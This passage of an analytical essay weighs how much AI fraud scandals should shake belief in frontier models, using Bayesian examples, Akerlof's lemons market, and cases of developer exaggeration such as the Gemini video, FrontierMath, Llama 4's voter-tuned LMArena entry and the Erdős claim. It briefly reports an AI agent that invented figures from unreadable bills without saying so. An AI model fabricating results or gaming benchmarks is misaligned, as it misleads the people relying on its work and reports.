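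Bender and Hanna's work supports the middle conclusion. Bender warns against "citations to the future", in which sellers admit that a product has problems but ask people to judge it by what a later version will do. That is sound advice about any developer's promises. But by the same rule, people should judge today's models on today's evidence, which Bender and Hanna did not have when they were writing in late 2024.

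### One exposure and the whole field

In a popular joke, AI stands for "Actually Indians". The joke condenses an argument that spread widely when Builder.ai collapsed. On June 5, the political blog Crooks and Liars (2025) introduced the story with "Dude, I TOLD you AI was vaporware!" The humour site Cracked made a similar point in *Three Times A.I. Was Just People*, joking that AI looks like a looming threat but often turns out to be "just some dude".

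The critics have a reasonable argument. Builder.ai had Microsoft's backing, and professional investors had examined it. If they could not tell what was going on inside the company, ordinary people have little hope of judging any AI company from the outside. And in one case after another, work credited to AI has turned out to be done by people, so critics see little reason to expect the remaining companies to be different.

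A list of exposures can't show how common fakes are, because journalists and prosecutors investigate companies that have made somebody suspicious, and working software isn't news. The investors' mistake in believing these companies is a good reason to distrust what a company says about itself, but it isn't evidence about a model that the public can try.

Builder.ai is also a particularly poor example, because the story of 700 engineers posing as an AI was false. The story has persisted despite corrections. An essay in Cordite Poetry Review lists Builder.ai among modern Mechanical Turks and repeats as fact that hundreds of engineers were told to imitate AI.

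Crooks and Liars added that AI cannot solve problems whose solutions are not already in its data. That is a claim about capability, which can be tested by giving a model a problem that nobody has solved. A bankruptcy in London can't confirm it. This is the weakest of the arguments here, and the only one that goes straight from a scandal to the broad conclusion. It also abandons Taylor's main concern, which was that people notice and value the hidden workers, because the joke ridicules them.

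### Predictive and generative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have probably done more than anyone to popularise the phrase "AI snake oil", but they reject the broad conclusion. Their book begins with a thought experiment in which people have only the word "vehicle" for everything from bicycles to spacecraft. People would argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side meant bikes and the other meant trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, they would ring their car dealers to ask when the faster models were coming. Fraudsters would thrive because buyers wouldn't know what to believe.

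The authors think the term "artificial intelligence" is roughly like the word "vehicle" in a world that has no separate words for bicycles and rockets. The analogy extends to scandals. If a company in that world sold bicycles that fell apart, newspapers would report a vehicle fraud, and some readers would begin to doubt that rockets could fly.

Their most important distinction is between predictive and generative AI. They describe recent progress in generative AI as "genuine and remarkable", though they considered the products immature and unreliable in 2024. They write that predictive AI often does not work at all. In one of their cases, a system estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. Her insurance payments stopped when the time was up, although she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help.

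They argue that such failures happen because the data often lacks the facts that decide someone's future. Take three defendants of the same age, with the same criminal record and family history. One regrets the crime, another is innocent, and the third intends to finish what he started. The software gives all three the same score. People also change their behaviour once they know how a system scores them. Designers of one kidney allocation scheme wanted to favour the patients who, according to software, would live longest after a transplant. They dropped the idea partly because it would have rewarded patients for letting their kidneys fail while they were young.

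More computing power doesn't supply the missing facts, and Kapoor told VentureBeat that such tools cannot work no matter which model or how much data a company uses. Writing a program or summarising a report doesn't require knowing how a stranger's life will turn out, and a better model can do these tasks better. Failure in predictive AI is therefore weak evidence about generative AI, whose successes are no reason to trust software that claims to spot future criminals.

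The distinction depends on the task, however, so the same model can fall on both sides of it. An employer who asks a chatbot which applicant will perform best is using a generative model to predict a person's future, and the model will face the same obstacles. Another of the authors' criticisms does apply to frontier models. Narayanan warned in the same interview that a score on a test such as the bar exam means very little unless the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the system.

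Narayanan, whom people quote in support of the broad conclusion, has explained that his 2019 slides were almost entirely about predictive AI. Those slides, which made him famous, said that much of what companies were selling as AI "does not and cannot work". In *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in August 2026 that Narayanan stressed that the snake-oil criticism largely does not extend to generative AI. He still criticises some of the hype around generative AI, but he called the technology "very useful for every knowledge worker". He had used it to make about 50 apps for his children, one of them in 15 minutes.

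Small apps for one family are weak evidence that every knowledge worker will benefit. The statement matters more as a correction, because it means nobody can fairly cite the leading critic of AI snake oil as saying that generative AI is snake oil too. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly support the narrow conclusion and have some sympathy with the middle one. In May 2026, their newsletter carried a post on whether Google's AI agents had really built an operating system for $916, with a subtitle about the importance of independent evaluation.

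### Doubts about speed

Since 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor have concentrated on a different kind of skepticism, about how fast AI will change the world. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, though people had to decide how to use them. The essay describes current AI, predicts how it will develop in the foreseeable future, and recommends how to treat it. It rejects the view that AI is something like a separate species that may soon become superintelligent.

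The reasoning depends on a series of steps between a new capability and its effects. Narayanan gives an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Researchers invent large language models, and companies turn them into products such as code editors. Individuals then begin making simple apps. People and organisations adapt more deeply only after that, perhaps to a world in which everyone has highly personalised software. Each step has its own delays. For instance, even if a new model is better at diagnosis, a hospital has to deal with regulations, liability and staff habits before it can change how it treats patients.

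The delays would be the same even if every AI company were scrupulously honest. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), after the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people and interest in their essay surged. They found the surge strange because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept their thesis. A fraud at a start-up has just as little bearing on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are not AI skeptics, despite what the title might suggest.

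Some of their evidence is striking. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, which suggests that one change to a product can remove some of the delays. In medicine, about 11% of doctors in an American survey used chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12% did in 2024. These figures are too old to tell us much about adoption in late 2026.

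The main dispute is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, treats it as central because it could make progress extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a model can't remove external obstacles, such as regulation and slow-moving institutions, by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives. A newer reply, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but isn't evidence that the thesis is false.

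Narayanan repeated the qualification in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul on July 9, 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that the framework remains correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, and said he wasn't especially worried about self-improvement. In August, he and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes a direct test of whether self-improvement is close.

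The underlying paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers gave frontier AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers make a very small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then. These critics accept that the agents can do the engineering alone but doubt that they can yet do the research, which is a very different objection from suspecting that humans are secretly doing the work.

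## Working out how far a scandal should change a belief

Anyone who reads about an AI fraud has to decide how much less to believe other claims about AI. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives a way to work this out. Nobody has exact numbers for AI scandals, but applying the rule to estimates shows which features of a scandal matter and roughly how much.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how a piece of evidence should change the probability that someone gives to a claim. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 80% has odds of 4, because it is four times as likely to be true as false. In the form given in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, the calculation is a single multiplication:

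posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if this ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence is irrelevant, however shocking it is.

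The online explainer *Bayes' rule, odds form* uses a murder mystery as an example. A detective thinks Reverend Green is ten times as likely as Mrs White to be the killer, then learns that the killer used a wrench. White would have chosen a wrench 90% of the time and Green 60% of the time, so the detective should multiply the odds by 60/90, or two-thirds. The wrench counts in Green's favour, but he is still about 6.7 times as likely as White to be guilty. Most AI scandals should change beliefs about frontier models by about this much, or less.

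### Ten frauds and one dishonest developer

The claim that frontier models can complete day-long software tasks needs a precise meaning before it can be tested. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. By this definition, the claim is that the best models have a 50% time horizon of at least eight hours on self-contained software tasks.

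Suppose a reader thinks this is 80% likely. The probabilities in this example are illustrative. The reader could reasonably start higher, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that frontier models can do day-long tasks, and prosecutors then charge the founder of an AI start-up with fraud. Such a case is slightly more likely if the models can't do these tasks, because slightly more start-ups will have promised things they can't deliver. If the chance of such a case is 95% when the claim is false and 90% when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The odds fall from 4 to 3.79, and the reader's confidence from 80% to about 79%.

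A scandal is likely whether or not frontier models are capable, because there are so many AI companies. If 1,000 start-ups each had a 1% chance of being exposed for fraud, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would be exposed is above 99.99%. That chance would be nearly the same if frontier models were much better or worse.

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that such events should usually change our beliefs only slightly. He imagines someone who can't decide between two theories, one giving a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak and the other a 10% chance. After one such pandemic, this person's estimate for the next decade should rise only from about 21% to 27.5%. Similarly, anyone who already expected some AI start-ups to be frauds should change their view only slightly when another one collapses.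 Alexander allows exceptions, including events that someone had thought almost impossible. An investor who was sure that Microsoft's backing guaranteed an honest company should have learned a lot from Builder.ai, but mostly about how far to trust Microsoft's backing.

If ten frauds were independent pieces of evidence, the reader could multiply the odds by the ratio ten times. The odds would fall to 2.33 and the belief to about 70%. But the frauds probably aren't independent. When investors are desperate to invest in AI, dishonest founders in many companies have the same reason to lie. Suppose that the chance of such an investment boom is 90% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false, and that any boom is practically certain to produce at least ten frauds. The reader can then infer from the first fraud that there is a boom. The other nine add almost nothing, because the reader should already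 expect them, and the belief stays at about 79%. In reality some frauds have separate causes, so the right answer is somewhere between 70% and 79%.

People find it hard to allow for this kind of overlap. In experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people count the same information twice when it reaches them by several routes. They name the news media as a prime example. Their online appendix reports that the median error, on their measure, was 0.68 among people who received overlapping information and 0.05 among those who did not. In a simpler version of the task, the median error with overlapping information was zero, so people may do better when the overlap is easy to see. The viral story about Builder.ai's 700 engineers appeared in many publications, but it came from one post, so it should have counted as one piece of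 evidence.

Even accurate stories can mislead, because working software isn't newsworthy. The essayist Gwern points out in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that someone can collect more and more true examples from the news while their picture of the world becomes less accurate.

Now suppose a frontier developer misreports its own test results and outsiders find out. A developer whose models can do day-long tasks has less need to cheat, though it might still do so to look better than a rival. Say the chance of this discovery is 20% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. The ratio is 0.4, so the odds fall from 4 to 1.6 and the belief falls to about 62%. This one case lowers the belief more than ten start-up frauds would, even if the reader wrongly treated the frauds as independent.

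The ratios don't depend on where someone starts, so the same calculation works for a skeptic who thinks the claim is only 20% likely.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 80% | Belief after starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One start-up fraud | 0.95 | 79% | 19% |
| Ten frauds, treated as independent | 0.58 | 70% | 13% |
| Ten frauds from one investment boom | 0.95 | 79% | 19% |
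| A frontier developer misreports its tests | 0.40 | 62% | 9% |

Lowering someone's belief from 80% to 20% would require evidence 16 times as probable if the claim were false as if it were true. With the ratio used here, that would take 52 independent start-up frauds. Readers who disagree with these numbers can substitute their own, but anyone who thinks a single fraud should destroy belief in frontier models would have to explain why such a fraud would be so improbable if the models worked.

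### What makes a scandal informative

The ratio depends heavily on whether the exposed company built the frontier model being judged. Nate built its own shopping system, so that system's alleged failure is very weak evidence about GPT or Claude. If a product built on a frontier model fails, that is somewhat better evidence, but the fault may lie in the software around the model. A scandal at the model's developer bears most directly on the model, because the developer built it and also runs many of the tests that people rely on.

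The size of the drop also depends on what the reader's belief rests on. The fall to 62% assumes that the original 80% came from something other than the tests that turned out to be false. If a reader started at 50% and went up to 80% only because of a developer's published scores, and those scores were invented, the reader must go back to 50% before counting the dishonesty itself. Applying the ratio of 0.4 there gives about 29%. A reader who relied on tests by outsiders loses much less confidence, as does one who relied on several developers, since the claim could be true of one company's models even if another company lied about its own.

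Old cases are weak evidence about current models. METR's measured time horizons were around one hour in March 2025, so someone could have truthfully reported that month that the best models failed at day-long tasks, and that report would be compatible with Kinniment and colleagues' results from November 2026. For a fraud from 2021, the founder's decisions could not have depended on what models would be able to do five years later, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

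A scandal could justify a very large change in belief. If investigators found that people had secretly written a frontier model's answers in a test, the result would be worthless, and anyone who had trusted it would have to reassess the model's abilities without it. None of the start-up cases involved anything like this.

### When it pays to fake a machine with people

A company that secretly pays people to do a machine's work gives up most of the savings from automation. The obvious reason to do this is that the machine can't do the work well enough. Such a scandal is therefore good evidence that the company's machine couldn't do that particular task well enough at that particular time.

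Someone might, for instance, have thought it 50% likely that in 2021 software could reliably shop unaided on any retailer's website. If such software had existed, Nate would have had little reason to use hundreds of contractors. If the chance of finding those contractors was 10% with such software and 60% without it, the odds that it existed should fall to one-sixth of what they were, which lowers the belief from 50% to about 14%. Provided that prosecutors are right about the facts, the allegations should greatly change a belief about shopping software in 2021, even though they barely affect a belief about today's frontier models.

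This argument depends on how AI compares with people on price and quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares people with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task. One agent system cost $0.94 per task when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. But the agents succeeded much less often, and some made up data. With models of that quality, a dishonest seller who wanted good results could still have a reason to secretly have people do the work.

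The seller could also combine AI and human work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, estimates the time and cost when experts let a model try first, check the result, and do the job themselves if it keeps failing. In the scenarios analysed, this could save time and money even after counting the checking. A seller who works this way doesn't need to fake the AI but may be tempted to understate how often people step in, which is the sort of exaggeration at issue in the dispute over Just Walk Out.

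By August 2026, models could attempt much longer jobs at modest prices. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that an attempt at a long AI research and development task cost, on average, from $3.90 with LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 cost $16.50 per attempt and scored 0.772 on the best of three attempts, compared with 0.790 for Opus. Three GPT-5.5 attempts would cost about $50, while an engineer paid, say, $50 an hour costs $400 for an eight-hour day. When a model can do a task, a company that commits fraud by secretly giving the task to engineers would usually pay more than if it used the model.

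Very cheap labour might still beat a model on some jobs. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), the cost of using models has not fallen evenly across tasks, and running one also involves integration, maintenance and oversight. A founder might also hire people because the company's own engineers never got the model to work. If a company were caught in late 2026 using people to fake AI, that would therefore be a reason to ask whether models are still bad at that task. The company would also find it hard to keep its workers from using AI. In the 2025 comparison, where people could choose their own tools, AI played some part in 24.5% of the human workflows.

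The cost argument does not apply to invented customers or revenue, as alleged at iLearningEngines, because a founder can forge a contract as easily when the software is excellent as when it is poor.

### The market for lemons

A buyer who distrusts every AI company after a few scandals may be acting sensibly, even though the scandals are weak evidence about frontier models. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why with the example of second-hand cars. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", or bad car, and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

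In Akerlof's worked example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so it would be best for everyone if all the cars were sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average quality falls to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no one trades.

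Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheats take from their customers and the loss from driving honest sellers out of business. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credited him and his fellow Nobel laureates with transforming how economists think about markets.

AI start-ups fit the model fairly well. An investor who can't tell a working system from a call centre should offer less for both, even without believing that any particular founder is lying, and honest founders suffer for it. This supports the narrow conclusion well, and it justifies caution towards companies that nobody has accused of anything.

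Akerlof's argument doesn't justify broad skepticism of AI capabilities. In his example, the excellent cars still exist and their owners keep driving them. The market collapses only because buyers can't identify them. Similarly, a buyer can refuse to pay for an untested AI product and still believe that some AI is very good.

The reason for discounting every seller also weakens when buyers can easily test quality. Akerlof's buyers learn what a car is like only after owning it for a while, whereas a programmer can quickly check code written by a public model by running it. Akerlof also describes institutions that reduce the problem, such as guarantees, professional licences and brand names. Customers can retaliate against a brand by no longer buying from it, which matters more to a company selling monthly subscriptions than to a founder who needs to deceive investors once.

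A few trials, however, won't reveal a failure that happens once in ten thousand uses, and customers can't try a model that its developer keeps for internal use. For claims about safety or unreleased models, buyers and the public are still in much the same position as Akerlof's car buyers and have good reason to want evidence from someone other than the seller.

### Fraud and growth in the dot-com boom

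In the late 1990s people often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. The head of Level 3, a network company, cited similar growth to financial analysts as proof that the supply of optical fibre couldn't meet demand.

Andrew Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, calculated what would happen if internet traffic doubled every three months. It would grow by a factor of 16 in a year and almost 17 million in six years. Given the known traffic at the end of 1994, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

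The claim was false, but traffic was growing extremely fast. Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, estimated that it had roughly doubled every year since 1997, faster than in any other communications service. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network grew by 88% a year between 1996 and 2001. The famous figure had some basis, since traffic did double every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996.

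Techdirt's *The Internet Was Never Growing So Fast* named staff at the telecoms company WorldCom as the biggest promoters of the myth about internet growth. A later message to a network engineers' mailing list, *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, complicates this account. A US Commerce Department paper of April 1998 attributed the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days to UUNET, WorldCom's internet business. But between 1998 and 2000, the company's claims seem to have been about its network's capacity rather than its traffic. At the end of 2000, a UUNET executive said traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

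According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the telecoms crash of 2000 came when investors realised that capacity greatly exceeded demand. Internet traffic was still about doubling each year. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud. Someone who concluded from this that the internet was mostly hype would have been badly wrong, and so would someone who bought telecoms shares because they believed the growth figures.

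Fraud and progress can grow together because real progress makes false claims believable and attracts the money that dishonest people want. If improving models help cause the investment boom, frauds might be more probable when the claim about frontier models is true. Swapping the two chances, so that fraud has a 95% chance if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, would raise the reader's belief from 80% to about 81%. A start-up scandal is such weak evidence that it is unclear whether it should raise or lower the belief, though it would be perverse to treat fraud as good news about AI. The dot-com boom shows that a technology can succeed amid fraud and exaggeration, but it is only one case, chosen with hindsight, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

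Odlyzko settled the question about the internet by looking at traffic data, and people can check claims about AI's growth against data too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size also applied to the 27-hour result, the true figure could be about 12 hours, which is still longer than a working day.

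### Applying the same test to a vendor

People also make the opposite mistake and trust a product because frontier models are impressive. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a vendor's software can handle customer complaints unaided. The buyer then reads that a frontier model has solved a famous mathematical problem. That news is about equally likely whether or not the vendor's product works, so the buyer's estimate should stay at about 30%.

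When AI progress makes a once-impossible task possible, a vendor's claim to do it can become more plausible. But this also makes dishonest vendors' claims more plausible, and they may be quicker to take advantage of it. Even a vendor who really uses a good model may sell a bad product. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* describes an agent that couldn't extract the figures from scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Newer models are better, but a buyer should still check what they produce.

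A trial of the vendor's own product is much better evidence. If a working product would pass the trial 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, a pass should raise the buyer's belief from 30% to about 77%. That assumes the vendor can't cheat. If hidden staff could help a bad product pass 70% of the time, a pass should raise the belief only to about 33%. The buyer therefore needs a trial that people couldn't pass for the software, such as sending a thousand varied complaints at once and requiring a sensible answer to each within a minute.

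## Checking whether frontier developers exaggerate too

The middle conclusion depends mainly on how accurately frontier developers have described their models. Since 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each presented a model, score or forecast more favourably than the facts justified.

### Google's Gemini video

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video of someone drawing, gesturing and playing games while an AI voice responded. Gemini seemed to recognise the drawings, make up games and follow a sleight-of-hand trick in live conversation.

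The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson found that the conversation in Google's Gemini video had not happened as shown. Google told her it had assembled the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to Deseret News (2023). Editing added the speech and sped up the exchange. The typed prompts matter because they can contain hints that viewers never see.

Google had disclosed some of this. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". Only viewers who clicked "more" saw the note underneath, which said Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. A linked post explained how Google had made the demonstration.

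Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google, defended the video by writing that the prompts and outputs were "real, shortened for brevity", as quoted in Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*. Another vice president called the video "completely real", according to Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. Neither answer addressed the complaint, which was about how Gemini had received the prompts and how fast it had replied. Google also acknowledged that Gemini sometimes failed the cup trick, so the video was a poor guide to its reliability too.

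The National Advertising Division, which monitors American advertising for the industry, later opened an inquiry. Google agreed to unlist the video in September 2024, nine months after publishing it (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024). The division never ruled on whether the video was misleading. In 2025 Google released a version of Gemini that talks with people about what their phone's camera is showing, roughly as the video had depicted.

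### FrontierMath and contaminated tests

A developer can also mislead people with a test score that is perfectly accurate. One way this happens is contamination, in which the questions on a test get into the data used to train the model:

1. Someone publishes a test with its answers.
2. A developer gathers text from the internet to train a model, and the test is in it.
3. The model learns to reproduce some of the answers.
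4. The developer gives the model the test, and it recalls those answers instead of working them out.

Suppose a model can solve 40 of a test's 100 questions and has also memorised the answers to 20 questions chosen at random. On average, it could not have solved 12 of those 20, so it will score about 52. It would score about 40 on a new test of the same difficulty, and this gap can arise without anyone cheating.

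FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was supposed to avoid contamination by including only new, unpublished problems (Fortune, 2025). In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder.

The following month, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch AI had not disclosed OpenAI's role until the day of the o3 announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the test, and most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

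Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, but conceded that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

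A developer with access to the answers could train a model on them, or compare several versions of a model on the test and announce whichever did best. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the withheld problems.

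In December 2024, OpenAI said o3 had scored 25% when allowed to use a great deal of computing power. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%. This large gap doesn't show that OpenAI invented the first score or that contamination inflated it. Besides OpenAI's heavy use of computing power in the December test, Epoch AI used a newer version of the problem set, and the released o3 was not the same model as the one OpenAI had tested.

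So OpenAI's most likely fault is that it advertised a result from conditions its customers would not have. The released model scored less than half the announced figure, but even 10% was five times the previous record, so a reader who dismissed the announcement as hype would have missed a big improvement.

### Llama 4 and selective reporting

Selective reporting means running several tests and publishing only the best result. The website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows why this matters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

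A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. If a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model, some will be rated slightly too high and others slightly too low. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true value. The developer can then publish that rating and withdraw the other versions, and the published rating is too high even though every vote is genuine.

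*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that LMArena let a few favoured companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered models on the live site and found that submitting several versions could improve a company's ranking even when the versions were identical. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and pointed out that it had published a policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024.

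A developer can also tune a model to please the voters. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Small print in the announcement mentioned that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. Users noticed that the version on the site gave much longer answers and used far more emojis.

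LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it a few days later. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

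This is a worse case than o3, because Meta tuned its model for the contest whose result it advertised. It's also closer to the start-up scandals, since customers could not get the version that earned the score. But the trick was possible only because voters preferred the experimental version's answers, which the model itself wrote.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI claimed a mathematical discovery that had not taken place. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, tracks on a website. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

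Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't personally know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which made a successful literature search sound like ten mathematical discoveries. The search was still useful because it found solutions that a specialist had missed.

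Olson, who had exposed the Gemini video, treated the episode as evidence about the technology as well as the company. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), she wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". That inference has held up poorly, since about a year later an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Bloom's correction showed that GPT-5 had not solved these ten problems, but it gave very little evidence about what the next models would do.

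### Forecasts about who writes the code

Executives' forecasts are harder to judge than test scores because they are often too vague to disprove easily. In April 2025, for example, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said of one project that "in the next year probably … maybe half the development" would be done by AI, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific prediction in March 2025. He said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", which meant by September. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, though people often omit the "may" when they quote him.

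If he meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong about September. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, which was fair, though it isn't a measurement.

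*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested a more generous reading of the forecast, in which Amodei meant only his own company. Seven months after the forecast, he told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic added to its shared codebase. Part of its evidence came from private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

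By early 2026 the gap was closing. In March, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) began as a skeptical look back at the forecast but concluded that Amodei's main mistake was oversimplifying. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were already making bolder claims, with Fortune (2026) reporting in January that some said AI now wrote 100% of the code. That may have been true of some engineers' own work, but not of Anthropic as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the company's figure at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

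Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gave a higher figure for September 2026. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an automated summary on a Chinese financial news site, Claude wrote over 90% of that month's contributions to the codebase. A French technology site also put 90% in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026). A company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a filing, so this figure is more trustworthy than a remark in an interview.

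Amodei's forecast therefore seems to have come true at Anthropic after about 18 months, three times the longest delay he gave. His critic, Redwood Research, had guessed nine to fifteen months, which may also have been slightly too optimistic. Elsewhere the share is lower or unknown. Google reported in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. On GitHub, where programmers around the world store and share code, AI agents started more than 40% of proposed changes in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That figure leaves out AI-written code that people submitted, so it doesn't show what share of all code AI writes.

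Amodei's forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the timing. His later claim that it was already "absolutely true" is more troubling, because he was describing the current situation at his own company, which he was in a position to check.

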